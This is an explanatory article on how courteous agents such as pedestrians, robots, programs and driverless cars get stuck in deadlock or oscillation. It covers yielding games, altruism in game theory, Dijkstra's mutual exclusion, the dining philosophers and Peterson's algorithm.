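# Deadlock and oscillation among agents that give way to each other

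## What does it mean for courteous agents to get stuck?

Deadlock and oscillation are two ways in which agents that share a space or a resource fail to make progress, even though nothing outside them stands in the way. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions: a pedestrian, a warehouse robot, a driverless car, a computer program. One of several causes is *deference*, the habit of giving another agent's claim priority by default. A deferential agent does well among assertive partners, but when two deferential agents meet, each may wait for the other to go first (deadlock), or both may repeatedly step aside in the same direction (oscillation). Computer scientists have worked on the problem since about 1960 and still do. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on language models in nine small coordination games. One of the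 games, a narrow tunnel, isolates a tie-breaking problem that has also occurred in driverless cars on the road.

### Two people in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other along a corridor. It is wide enough for two side by side, except at a doorway halfway along, which fits only one. Both people are polite and neither speaks. Here are three ways the meeting can go.

| Step | At the doorway: both wait | In the open corridor: both sidestep | At the doorway: both start, then stop |
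|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both stop short of the door | They come face to face | Both stop short of the door |
| 2 | Each waits for the other | Both step towards the north wall | Each sees the other standing still and steps forward |
| 3 | Each waits | Both step towards the south wall | Each sees the other coming and steps back |
| 4 | Each waits | Both step north again | Both step forward again |
| 5 | Each waits | Both step south again | Both step back again |

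The pair who only wait are in *deadlock*, meaning every agent waits for another and none will ever move. Oracle's tutorial for the programming language Java illustrates this with two courteous friends, Alphonse and Gaston. By their rules, a friend who bows must stay bowed until the other has had a chance to bow back. If both bow at the same moment, neither ever straightens up.

The people in the other two columns are in *livelock*, a state in which agents keep acting in response to each other but none makes progress. Oracle illustrates it with Alphonse and Gaston in a corridor, who dodge to the same side each time and are "too busy responding to each other to resume work". *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on robots in logistics, describes two warehouse robots that reach for the same shelf location, detect a possible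 collision, and each retreat to let the other in. The start-and-stop column matches an example in course notes from the University of Virginia, in which agents detect a deadlock, back off, try again and land in the same deadlock.

Both moving pairs also show *oscillation*, the repeated reversal of a choice. Livelock and oscillation overlap, but agents can be in livelock without repeating themselves if they keep trying new detours that lead nowhere, as the logistics thesis points out. Oscillation can also be brief, and people who meet in corridors usually sway once or twice and then get past each other. Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015), in *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, recorded this with motion capture in 17 pairs of walkers. They identified the hesitation by comparing two kinds of encounter, one in which each walker had to judge what the other would do and one in which the direction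 of avoidance was fixed beforehand.

In *starvation*, one agent waits forever while at least one other gets through. Suppose a steady stream of people comes through the doorway from one side while a polite person on the other side waits for a gap that never comes. An observer who only counts how many people pass through the door will see nothing wrong.

Someone who watches a few steps of an encounter can't be sure what will happen next, let alone whether the agents will stay stuck forever. The observer sees a *standoff*, which is any encounter in which the agents visibly make no progress, whatever the cause. Published usage is looser than these definitions. *GameChat* (2025), a paper on robot navigation, counts a deadlock once no robot can move toward its goal for a few seconds. In *On deadlock, livelock, and forward progress* (2005), Ho, Smith and Hand complained that writers on computing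 had used "livelock" to mean starvation, endless execution or simply a lack of progress. They grouped deadlock and livelock under the word "standstill" and proposed detecting both with a timer that goes off when a program fails to reach its next expected state.

A standoff may begin even when no one means to give way. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, describes a cleaning robot that could have moved out of the way but stopped directly in front of two groups of passengers. The robot had not stopped to let them pass. The passengers stopped too, because it was unclear whether they should wait or go, and eventually walked around it, one group on each side.

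### The yielding game

At the doorway each person has two actions, to go or to yield, so a single round has four possible outcomes.

| | Second person yields | Second person goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First person yields** | Nobody passes | The second passes, then the first |
| **First person goes** | The first passes, then the second | They collide in the doorway |

Any encounter like this is a *yielding game*, in which each agent chooses to go or to yield and the best outcome needs exactly one of them to go. The waiting pair stay forever in the top left cell of the table, where both yield. The pair who start and stop alternate between that cell and the bottom right one, where both go, and they avoid colliding only because they react quickly.

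Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for this. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. When chance is involved, game theorists normally assume that players compare probability-weighted average payoffs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

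*Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a chapter of Osborne's (2004) game theory textbook, describes two pedestrians approaching each other in an open corridor. Each steps to their own left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and each gets a payoff of 1. If one chooses left and the other right, they collide and each gets 0. Both-left is a Nash equilibrium because a walker who switched alone would cause a collision, and both-right is one for the same reason. Either could become a *convention*, a regular way of coordinating that each person follows because they expect the others to, although another way would also have worked.

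A third equilibrium is bad for both pedestrians. It uses a *mixed strategy*, which is a choice made at random with set probabilities. Suppose each pedestrian picks left or right with probability ½. Left and right then work equally well against the other pedestrian, so neither gains by changing strategy. But left-right and right-left each occur with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and both lead to a collision, so half of all encounters end in one.

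The last term is *symmetry*, a situation in which the agents have the same rule and the same view, so nothing distinguishes their roles. Osborne's pedestrians can be symmetric and still pass cleanly if they have a firm rule, such as each stepping to their own left. For the pair in the table to keep blocking each other, one must step left when the other steps right, perhaps because both head for whichever wall seems to have more room. At the doorway, however, two agents that apply the same rule to the same view, with no element of chance, will choose the same action. In a yielding game both matching outcomes are bad, although with ordinary payoffs the two good outcomes are equilibria. The agents need a *tie-breaker*, which is any rule, signal or random draw that gives symmetric agents different roles.

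### Courtesy and greed

Two people standing still at a door may each be holding back to let the other through, or they may have pushed in together and gotten stuck, each waiting for the other to back out. A timer that measures progress would show the same standstill in both cases, although one person needs to go ahead in the first and back out in the second.

Replacing one of the two people shows whether courtesy or greed caused the standoff. If it was courtesy, a more assertive replacement ends the standoff by walking through the door that the other person has left free, while a more yielding one changes nothing. In a standoff caused by greed, a more assertive replacement only pushes harder, but a more yielding one ends it by backing out.

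*Human Height Is Positively Related to Interpersonal Dominance in Dyadic Interactions* gives some idea of how the pairings turn out among real walkers. The experimenters' assistants walked in a straight line against the flow of a crowded shopping street and avoided looking at oncoming pedestrians. Some pedestrians moved aside, but 70% of encounters with those who did not ended in some physical contact, often just a brush of the arms, although the assistants had instructions to dodge at the last moment.

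Swapping an agent shows what would end a standoff, but it doesn't always show what the agents intended. The passengers in front of the cleaning robot got past by taking the initiative. This would also have worked with a courteous robot, but the cleaning robot was not being courteous.

The difference between courtesy and greed also shows up in the formal theory of deadlock. In 1971 Edward Coffman and colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock over resources, and the logistics thesis applies them to warehouses. The wedged pair meet all four. Each occupies part of the doorway that the other cannot use at the same time (mutual exclusion), each keeps that part while waiting for the rest (hold and wait), nobody can force either of them out (no preemption), and each waits for what the other has (circular wait). The polite pair fail the second condition, because the doorway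 is empty and neither of them holds any part of it. They are deadlocked only under a broader definition, used by Ho and colleagues, in which each agent waits for an event that only another agent in the group can cause. According to Ho and colleagues, most tools that look for deadlock in a running program search for a loop of held resources and pending requests. A purely courteous deadlock would contain no such loop.

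### "After you" in computing

Computing ran into the problem when several programs had to share something that only one could use at a time, such as a printer. In 1965 Dijkstra, in *Solution of a Problem in Concurrent Programming Control*, set it out in general form. Some number N of computers each run a program that repeats for ever, and each program contains a "critical section". The computers can communicate only by reading and writing in a common store. The task, now known as mutual exclusion, is to program them so that no two are ever in their critical sections at once. Lamport (2015), in *The Computer Science of Concurrency*, dates the whole field from this paper, which fills a single page. Dijkstra imposed four requirements on a solution:

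1. It must treat all N computers alike, with no fixed order of priority.
2. It may assume nothing about their relative speeds, not even that the speeds stay constant.
3. A computer that stops well outside its critical section must not block the others.
4. When several computers are about to enter, there must be no set of speeds at which the decision about who goes first is put off for ever.

He added to the fourth requirement that he would not accept any construction in which "'After you'-'After you'-blocking" was still possible, even if improbable. The first requirement makes this hard because it rules out the easiest tie-breaker, a permanent ranking, yet under the fourth somebody must still go.

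In *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms*, Lamport (2021) finds it remarkable that the fourth requirement must hold in every possible run of the program. He writes that it is not hard to find algorithms that prevent collisions but permit this kind of blocking, and that Dijkstra probably expected some people to think them correct because the blocking would rarely last. The requirement still allows starvation. It guarantees only that some computer enters, and under Dijkstra's own algorithm one computer can enter and leave repeatedly while another waits forever.

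Three years later, Dijkstra's *Co-operating sequential processes* (1968) presented several failed attempts at mutual exclusion between two programs, two of which correspond to greed and courtesy. In both, each program raises a flag to claim the critical section. In the greedy attempt, a program raises its flag and then waits until the other's flag is down. If both raise their flags before either checks, both wait forever. In the courteous attempt, a program that finds the other's flag up lowers its own and starts again. If their speeds happen to match, the two programs raise, check and lower their flags in step, and each always finds the other's flag up. A greedy program and a courteous one will normally both get through, because the greedy program keeps its flag up and can enter as soon as it checks while the other's flag is down. The swap at the doorway produces the same mixed pair from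 either kind of standoff.

Dijkstra conceded that the courteous attempt is good enough for everyday life. When a telephone call drops, both people redial, find the line engaged, hang up and wait a little. After a few tries one of them gets through, because people differ in how long they wait. Dijkstra wrote that he could not rely on this difference for machines because "our parties might very well be identical".

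### Why designers build deference in

Designers still build machines that give way because stopping is often the simplest way to guarantee a safety property. Lamport explains that a safety property asserts that something bad never happens, and a liveness property that something good eventually does. Yu and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications*, back up each robot's route planner with an emergency braking controller, which lets them prove that the robots in their scheme never collide. A collision is also usually worse than a delay, so a designer who cannot guarantee both safety and liveness will tend to choose safety.

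Deference also works well with partners who take the initiative, as many human drivers do. Aurora's *Making space for aggressive drivers on the highway* describes its automated driving system starting a lane change near Houston when another driver cut into the same space at the last minute. The system paused, let the car by and then finished the manoeuvre. This is one favourable episode that the company chose to publish, but yielding made sense because somebody had to, and the other driver was plainly not going to.

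The roles are not always so clear on the road. In Robotics 24/7's *CMU Researchers Develop Algorithm to Help Autonomous Vehicles Navigate Busy Streets*, a Carnegie Mellon University team describes oncoming drivers who must share a lane and balance aggression with cooperation, without knowing whether the other will stop or go. An automated vehicle that always pauses can rely on an impatient human driver to go first. Two such vehicles trying to enter the same gap might both pause and leave it empty. A vehicle tested mainly among human drivers will seldom have encountered that case.

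## Why does caring about the other agent not settle who goes first?

Two agents at a doorway may each want the other to get through and still not know whether to move. Caring about the other agent changes how much each outcome is worth, but in the same way for both, so they still have no way to take different roles. How much this matters depends on the payoffs, and in some games concern for others solves the problem completely.

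### A yielding game in numbers

Suppose the two agents meet once, choose at the same moment and cannot communicate. If one goes and the other yields, the one that goes gets 3 and the one that yields gets 2, because it has to wait. If both yield, neither gets through and each gets 0. If both go, they collide and each gets −10. The table lists the first agent's payoff first.

| | Second agent yields | Second agent goes |
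|---|---|---|
| **First agent yields** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| **First agent goes** | 3, 2 | −10, −10 |

Now let each agent value its own payoff plus *w* times the other's. At *w* = 0 both are selfish, and at *w* = 1 they count both payoffs equally. As *w* grows without limit, an agent's own payoff stops mattering to it and only the other's counts. Each agent then values the outcomes like this:

- going while the other yields: 3 + 2*w*
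- yielding while the other goes: 2 + 3*w*
- both yielding: 0
- both going: −10 − 10*w*

Whatever the value of *w*, an agent does best to go if its partner will yield and to yield if its partner will go. So the game always has two good equilibria, one with each agent going first. But symmetric agents have no way to pick between them, so the most they can do is go with the same probability, *p*.

For this to be an equilibrium, *p* must make going and yielding equally good, because otherwise each agent would simply take the better option every time. Going is worth (1 − *p*)(3 + 2*w*) − *p*(10 + 10*w*) on average, and yielding is worth *p*(2 + 3*w*). Setting the two equal gives

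*p* = (3 + 2*w*) / (15 + 15*w*)

| What each agent counts | Chance of going | Both yield | Exactly one goes | Both go | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own payoff (*w* = 0) | 1/5 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.80 |
| Both payoffs equally (*w* = 1) | 1/6 | 69% | 28% | 3% | 0.83 |
| Only the other's payoff | 2/15 | 75% | 23% | 2% | 0.80 |

Any tie-breaker that sends exactly one agent through, even a coin toss that both can see, gives a joint payoff of 5. Without one, selfish agents get a joint payoff of 0.80, and agents who value each other's payoff as much as their own get 0.83.

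Caring agents wait more often because the one who goes gets the larger share. A selfish agent gains 3 by stepping into an empty doorway, but an agent that counts only its partner's payoff gains 2 from the same step. A collision is as bad for the partner as for the agent itself, so a smaller risk of collision is enough to make the caring agent wait.

Agents with equal concern for each other both value every outcome at the joint payoff, which is 5, 0 or −20, so they no longer disagree about anything, including who goes first. They still both yield 69% of the time. If each goes with probability *p*, the average joint payoff is 10*p* − 30*p*², which is highest at *p* = 1/6. Equal concern already leads them to that probability, so they get the best result that identical agents can get by randomising separately in a single round.

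All of this assumes that the agents know the payoffs and weigh the risks. An agent that always yields out of habit gets 0 when it meets another like it, which is worse than any row of the table. A failed round may matter little if the agents can try again, but agents with fixed rules can repeat the same failure forever.

### When both yielding is a good result

Mutual yielding isn't always a loss. In the game of Chicken, two motorists speed towards each other, and one who swerves alone loses face. Each would most like to drive straight while the other swerves, but if both swerve, neither is hurt or humiliated. Many people would call that the fair and cooperative outcome.

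Someone who yields at the doorway wants the other to go, since a payoff of 2 is better than 0, whereas someone who swerves in Chicken would rather the other had swerved too.

*Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) analyses altruistic players using an idea from the French mathematician Claude Berge. In a Berge equilibrium, each player's payoff is as high as the other players can make it, given that player's own choice. In a two-player game, these are the ordinary Nash equilibria of the game with the players' payoffs swapped. Selfish drivers in Chicken have two equilibria, in each of which only one driver swerves. Drivers who care only about each other have a single equilibrium, the fair outcome in which both swerve.

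The doorway game has the same payoff order as a game called Leader. Each player does best by going while the other yields, second best by yielding while the other goes, worse if both yield, and worst if both go. Colman and colleagues find that the game has the same two equilibria whether each player tries to maximize their own payoff or the other player's. In each equilibrium, one player goes and the other yields.

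In a middle case, mutual yielding is fair but wasteful. Suppose that in a version of Chicken, both players get 2 if both yield, but if only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. When both yield, they get a total of 4 instead of 6. If they meet often, they would do better to take turns, but they would still need a way to decide whose turn it is.

### Two assistants choose a restaurant

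Ana and Ben want to have dinner together, and each has an assistant who books the restaurant. The assistants cannot reach each other. Ana's favourite restaurant is Thai and Ben's is Italian, but both would rather eat together at either than eat alone. If they end up at the same place, the one whose favourite it is gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they end up at different places, each gets 0.

Game theorists call this a Battle of the Sexes. It is also a yielding game, because Ana and Ben end up at the same restaurant only if exactly one of their assistants insists on its own client's favourite. When both insist, Ana waits at the Thai restaurant and Ben at the Italian one.

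If Ana's assistant cares only about Ben's payoff and Ben's assistant cares only about Ana's, they are playing the same game with the roles exchanged. Ana's assistant now values a dinner at the Italian restaurant at 3 and one at the Thai restaurant at 2, and Ben's assistant values them the other way round. If each books the restaurant the other side prefers, Ana sits alone at the Italian restaurant and Ben sits alone at the Thai one.

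In the mixed equilibrium, selfish assistants book their own client's favourite 60% of the time, while fully considerate assistants book the other client's favourite 60% of the time. Ana and Ben meet on 48% of evenings in both cases. If the assistants care equally about both clients, each might as well toss a coin, which raises the figure to 50%.

Colman and colleagues give a similar-looking example. A husband who loves jazz and a wife who loves classical music each buy a recording for their anniversary, and each picks what the other likes. This turns out well because the presents don't have to match.

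### Best for each, bad for the pair

Philosophers met the same difficulty in debates about utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is producing good consequences. Act-utilitarianism applies this view to single acts, so an act is right if no alternative available to the agent would have had better consequences. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) asks what happens when everyone acts rightly by this standard.

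In one thought experiment, the world has only two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, the world has a value of 10 units. If neither pushes, its value is 6, and if only one pushes, its value is 0. Neither agent can influence the other.

If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, they get 6 units. Whiff has done the right thing, because pushing alone would have reduced the total to 0, and the same is true of Poof. Yet they would have had 4 more units if both had pushed. Regan calls act-utilitarianism "indeterminate" because everyone can satisfy it in more than one way, and some ways are worse than others.

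It seems obvious that both should push, and Regan agrees that in some sense it is, but he points out that act-utilitarianism can't be the reason, because the agents also satisfy it if neither pushes. He also considers the argument that Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so the same act must be right for both, and the best thing for both to do is push. He answers with a second table, a yielding game in moral form, where the world is worth 4 if exactly one of them pushes, 3 if both push and 0 if neither does. The agents are still in identical positions, but they can get 4 only by acting differently, so requiring them to do the same thing limits them to 3.

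The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had suggested that in such cases each agent should randomise, using whatever probability would be best for everyone to use. In Regan's second table, that means pushing with probability 4/5, which gives 3.2 on average. Regan replies that 3.2 is still less than 4, and that the idea isn't really act-utilitarian. At the doorway, agents following Smart's rule each go with probability 1/6, as agents with equal concern already do, so they get the same 0.83.

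Another suggestion is that an agent who has no idea what its partner will do should treat the partner's two choices as equally likely. This works with the original buttons, because pushing averages 5 and not pushing averages 3. Regan calls this an accident of the numbers and changes them slightly to produce a case where the same reasoning leads the pair to a poor result. The reasoning does even worse in the doorway, where going averages −7.5 and yielding averages 2.5 for agents with equal concern, so both yield and nobody gets through.

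### Regan's remedy and a reply

Regan proposes a theory he calls co-operative utilitarianism. Each agent should first find out who else is willing and able to co-operate in bringing about the best consequences. Then it should do its part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside the group as given. If Whiff and Poof are both co-operators, they both push. If Poof isn't a co-operator and won't push, Whiff doesn't push either, and saves the 6 units.

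This works for the original buttons because there is a single best plan. The doorway has two equally good plans, so each agent may know that the other is a co-operator and still not know which plan the other is following. Colman and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in team reasoning, a related theory in which each player asks what the group wants and then does their part. They write that the theory is indeterminate if more than one combination of choices is best for the group.

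Others have objected to the first step, finding the co-operators. The economist Roy Harrod had earlier proposed a similar idea, which the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed as circular or self-contradictory. Regan spends two chapters and an appendix arguing that it is neither.

*Doing Our Best* (Hayward 2023) makes a related point with an example about altruists who must choose between working for political reform and giving to charity. Reform would do more good if enough of them took part. Each predicts that too few will and gives to charity, which makes the prediction true. Telling them all to do their part in the group's best plan helps only if enough of them accept that advice, and whether they will is another coordination problem. Hayward writes that "strictly conditional cooperators lack a trigger to initiate cooperation". They are like the polite pair at the doorway, except that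 each is waiting for the other to start cooperating.

The objection shows that good will and a shared theory are not enough unless each agent can also tell what the others will do. It doesn't show that Regan's theory is incoherent, since his co-operators would do well if they could recognise each other. Hayward looks to social norms that make people co-operate by default in certain situations, so that everyone can predict it. When two plans are equally good, he thinks it is enough for a third party to pick one at random and announce it. Both agents then have a reason to follow that plan because each expects the other to.

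### "What if everyone did that?"

Altruism is only one form of good will. People also ask what would happen if everyone behaved as they do. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) compares the two. The altruist is the agent with weight *w* in the doorway example. A moralist of degree *k* gives a weight of 1 − *k* to its actual payoff and a weight of *k* to the payoff it would get if the others did the same as it does.

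The moralist's question is very useful when everyone ought to do the same thing. In one game that Alger and Weibull study, people choose between norms A and B. Someone who follows A gains an amount *a* for each other person who also follows it, and B works the same way with a smaller amount *b*. Suppose everyone follows B. Altruists will keep following it however much they care about the others, because switching alone helps nobody. Moralists will switch to the better norm, even alone, if *k* is greater than *b*/*a*.

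Suppose two agents meet at a doorway, and each is a complete moralist, meaning that it chooses the action that would be best if everyone chose it. If both go, they collide, and if both yield, neither gets through. If each has to choose one or the other, both will yield, because waiting is better than colliding.

Even a mild moralist, with *k* = ¼, will yield to a partner that is certain to yield. Going would actually earn it 3, but it gives a weight of ¼ to the imagined case where the partner goes too, which would earn it −10. The weighted value of going is ¾ × 3 − ¼ × 10 = −0.25, which is less than the 0 it gets from yielding. An altruist with the same partner would go, whatever its value of *w*.

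Moralists who can randomise do no better than altruists. The formula for *p* is the same, with *k* in place of *w*, so complete moralists go one time in six and get 0.83 between them. Alger and Weibull show that this kind of match between altruists and moralists also holds in games where choices vary continuously. A moralist can do better by considering rules that give the two agents different roles even when everyone follows them, such as "whoever arrived first goes".

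### Where altruism does harm

At the doorway, altruism neither helps nor hurts much. In other games it creates a coordination problem that selfish agents don't have. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) demonstrates this with a simple game-theoretic model. It adds that partial altruism, where agents care somewhat about others but give their own payoff more weight, can lower total welfare even without a coordination problem.

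One of the games that Colman and colleagues list shows how a coordination problem can arise where there was none. The game can be seen as two people who can each make a sacrifice for the other. The results are as follows, with 4 as the best outcome for a person and 1 as the worst.

| | Second makes no sacrifice | Second makes a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| **First makes no sacrifice** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
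| **First makes a sacrifice** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |

*Modelling Altruistic Behaviour* builds a game from a short story about a husband and wife who sacrifice themselves for each other. If both are selfish, neither makes the sacrifice, and both end up with 3. If they care only about each other, each wants to make the sacrifice only if the other won't. They then need exactly one of them to do it, and if both do, both get their worst outcome. The paper argues that when everyone sacrifices themselves for others without coordinating, a conventional virtue can become a social vice.

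Altruism can also weaken long-term cooperation. People who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it, but the threat is milder when it comes from someone who cares about the other person. Alger and Weibull, following earlier work by Bernheim and Stark, give an example in which two people repeatedly share goods. Their cooperation lasts only if they value the future enough, and a weight of just 1/9 on the other's payoff raises that threshold by 40%.

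*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) partly shows how general this is, for large populations in which everyone has the same two options. Some people are selfish, and the rest choose whatever would increase total welfare at the margin. "Altruistic perversity" means that the worst equilibrium with altruists present is worse than the best one without them. Hill, Brown and Paarporn prove that this can happen only if the welfare function is convex and there are enough altruists. In terms of one player's payoffs, convexity means that the two outcomes in which both players do the same thing add up to more than the two in which they differ.

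In the paper's main example, two people who co-operate get 21 each and two who defect get 20 each. If only one co-operates, that person gets 1 and the defector gets 22. A selfish population always defects and gets 20. A population of altruists could all co-operate and get 21, but it can also be in equilibrium with about 47% co-operating. Average welfare is then about 16, a fifth less than in the selfish population and the lowest that any rate of co-operation produces. The altruists have no reason to change because a marginal change in either direction would not affect average welfare. Any larger disturbance would lead them towards higher welfare, so the example is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually does.

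The doorway fails the convexity test because the matching outcomes add up to 0 − 10 = −10 and the others to 3 + 2 = 5. The theorem of Hill and colleagues implies that altruists who count everyone equally cannot make matters worse in a game like this, which fits the small rise from 0.80 to 0.83.

### Where altruism helps

Altruism is most useful when helping someone is a good idea whatever they do in return. Suppose each of two people can give up 1 to give the other 3. If both help, each ends up with 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. Selfish people don't help, because whatever the other person does, each is better off by 1 if they refuse. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and its only equilibrium is that neither helps. An altruist who gives the other person's payoff a weight of *w* relative to their own helps if 3*w* is greater than 1. If both have a *w* above ⅓, the only equilibrium is that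 both help. Alger and Weibull derive thresholds of this kind for both altruists and moralists.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. Selfish hunters may get stuck hunting hares, because neither wants to go after a stag alone. Colman and colleagues show that hunters who care only about each other have a single equilibrium, in which both hunt the stag. Caring equally about both payoffs may not be enough, however. In one version they discuss, the hunters' joint payoff is 18 if both hunt the stag, 14 if both hunt hares and 8 if they split up. Someone who wants to maximise the total should still hunt hares if the other hunter is going to.

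However much an agent at the doorway cares about its partner, the considerate action depends on what the partner is going to do. Yielding helps a partner who is about to go, but it does nothing for one who is also standing still. The partner, in turn, is trying to work out what the first agent will do.

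## Why can agents that follow the same rule stay stuck for ever?

Symmetric agents fail at the doorway in a single round because they make the same choice. Computer scientists have proved that more rounds don't help if the agents use any method that leaves nothing to chance. Designers can find ways out by changing some of the proof's assumptions.

### Same rule, same view, same move

Two agents, A and B, follow the same rule. Each has an internal state, which includes everything it remembers. At every step, the rule turns an agent's state and what it sees into an action and a new state. The rule is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. A and B start in the same state and move simultaneously, and each sees the other exactly as the other sees it.

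1. At the first step, both feed the same state and the same view into the same rule, so they take the same action and enter the same new state.
2. Since both did the same thing, each still sees the other exactly as the other sees it.
3. The next step therefore begins with equal states and equal views, just as the first did, and so does every step after it.

There is never a step at which only one of them goes. This is true whatever rule they share, so giving both agents a longer memory or a better model of each other doesn't help. If the rule is to go after ten failed attempts, both reach ten at the same step and go together.

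*The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) attributes the classic version of this result to Angluin, in 1980. It concerns networks of computers, usually arranged in a ring, that have no names to tell them apart. No deterministic algorithm can elect a leader among them, meaning that exactly one computer ends in a different state from the rest, although a randomised algorithm can do so.

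### Responding to the last move

The start-and-stop pair from the corridor are a simple case. Suppose each agent makes the move that would have been best against the other's last move. At the doorway, each agent goes if the other yielded and yields if the other went.

| Step | Both respond at once | They respond in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both yield | Both yield |
| 1 | Both go | A responds and goes, while B still yields |
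| 2 | Both yield | B responds and keeps yielding |
| 3 | Both go | A responds and keeps going |

In the middle column, each response would have been right if the other agent had repeated its last move. In the right-hand column, the agents follow the same rule, but a single response takes them to an equilibrium, where neither wants to change. One response would also be enough if both had started by going, because the first agent to respond would back off and let the other through the doorway.

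*Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) contains a larger example, in which players propose frequencies to their neighbours and need the proposals to match. The proposals always settle when the players respond one at a time, but can return to their starting values every two rounds when all the players respond at once.

Often nobody controls when agents respond. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) proves that players who respond at arbitrary times can oscillate for ever if every player always has a single best response and the game has two or more equilibria in which no player randomises. The doorway game qualifies because it has one equilibrium for each order of passing. The theorem establishes only that endless oscillation is possible. At the doorway, it continues only if the two agents keep responding at the same moment. If each independently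 skipped half its turns at random, exactly one would respond in about half of all steps, and the first such step would end the standoff.

### The dining philosophers

Agents can get stuck even when they move in turn. The standard example is the dining philosophers puzzle. Dijkstra invented it in 1965 as an examination question, as Lamport recounts, and Tony Hoare later named it. Several philosophers sit at a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher thinks, gets hungry from time to time, and then needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. They can pick up only one at a time and can't take one from a neighbour's hand.

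Suppose everyone gets hungry at the same time and reaches for the left chopstick first. Each then holds one chopstick and finds the other in a neighbour's hand. If they all keep their chopsticks and wait, they are in deadlock. If they all put the left chopstick back and try again, they can repeat this for ever, which is called livelock.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no cleverer routine can guarantee that the philosophers avoid deadlock if they are deterministic and symmetric and the system is fully distributed. Symmetric means that all the philosophers have the same program and start in the same state. Fully distributed means that there is no central memory or referee, and each chopstick can communicate only with the two philosophers beside it.

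In the proof, a scheduler activates the philosophers one at a time around the table, each for a single action, and then starts again. In the first round all of them are due to take the same action, such as lifting the left chopstick if it is free. Each has a different left chopstick, so the order in which they act doesn't affect what any of them finds in that round. They all end the round in the same state, and the same is true of every later round. If one of them ever held two chopsticks at the end of a round, they all would, and there aren't enough chopsticks for that.

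At the doorway, B could see what A had just done, so the order of moves gave them different roles. The philosophers also move in order, but none of them can detect any sign of that order.

### Choosing a side at random

Lehmann and Rabin's solution is to let each hungry philosopher toss a coin:

1. Choose left or right, each with probability ½.
2. Wait until the chopstick on that side is free, and lift it.
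3. If the other chopstick is free, lift it too and eat.
4. If not, put the first one down and go back to step 1.

With probability one, whenever somebody is hungry, somebody will eventually eat. This holds even if a hostile scheduler can use the results of all past tosses to choose who acts next, provided that it keeps giving everyone turns and can't predict later tosses.

The key case is a pair of neighbours who have each chosen the chopstick on the side away from the other. If Plato sits to the left of Aristotle, Plato has chosen left and Aristotle right, so the chopstick between them is the second one that each will need. Neither will hold it while waiting for another, because a philosopher who gets a second chopstick can eat at once. Lehmann and Rabin show that in a supposed deadlock this arrangement would keep recurring, each time with at least an even chance that one of the two soon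 eats. The chance of ten failures in a row is therefore below one in a thousand. An endless run of failures is conceivable but has probability zero, which falls slightly short of Dijkstra's standard of ruling out even improbable blocking.

The algorithm doesn't prevent starvation. Lehmann and Rabin describe a schedule under which, with probability one, all but one of the philosophers starve. This happens because a philosopher who has just eaten can take the shared chopstick again while a neighbour is still hungry.

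Their second algorithm is for what they call courteous philosophers. Each philosopher signals hunger to both neighbours, and each pair of neighbours records which of them ate last. A philosopher may lift a first chopstick only if the neighbour on that side isn't hungry, if that neighbour was the last of the pair to eat, or if neither has eaten yet. With probability one, every hungry philosopher eventually eats. Courtesy does no harm here because only one of two neighbours can have eaten last, so the rule never makes both hold back for each other.

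Random choice does not always free stuck agents. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) show in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* that Lehmann and Rabin's algorithms fail on some layouts other than a simple ring, and propose a different algorithm based on random priorities. The agents' draws must also be independent. Two copies of a program that start their random-number generators from the same seed will make the same choices for ever, so the symmetry argument still applies to them.

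Agents also need a way to learn the result of the draw. *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (2025) studies anonymous computers whose messages carry no content, so a computer can detect only that a message has arrived. If the network is symmetric about one of its links, no randomised algorithm that ends with a final answer can elect a leader with probability above ½. The same limit applies to two agents at a doorway if each chooses once and independently. If each goes with probability *p*, exactly one goes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most ½. The philosophers can exceed this limit because they can see whether a chopstick is free and try again.

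### Courtesy with a memory

In 1981 Gary Peterson published an algorithm that gets two programs past "after you" without any randomness. Peterson kept the flags from Dijkstra's failed attempts and added one more variable, called *turn*, which both programs can overwrite. In the version that Groote and Keiren (2021) give in *Tutorial*, an introduction to designing distributed software, each program offers the turn to the other. Program A has these five lines, and B has the same lines with the names exchanged:

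1. A raises its flag.
2. A writes "B" in *turn*, which amounts to "after you".
3. A waits for as long as B's flag is up and *turn* contains "B".
4. A enters the critical section.
5. A leaves and lowers its flag.

If B isn't trying to enter, its flag is down and A goes straight through line 3. If both arrive together, both raise their flags, A writes "B" in *turn*, and B then overwrites it with "A". Since *turn* now contains "A", A enters and B waits. When A leaves and lowers its flag, B can enter. If A comes back before B has moved, line 2 makes A write "B" again, which offers B the turn, so A has to wait.

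The two programs can't both wait at line 3, because *turn* contains only one name. They can't both enter either, because the last one to write *turn* gives the turn to the other, whose flag is already up, so it has to wait. Groote and Keiren report that one program can overtake the other at most once. This can happen if the slower one stalls between raising its flag and giving away the turn.

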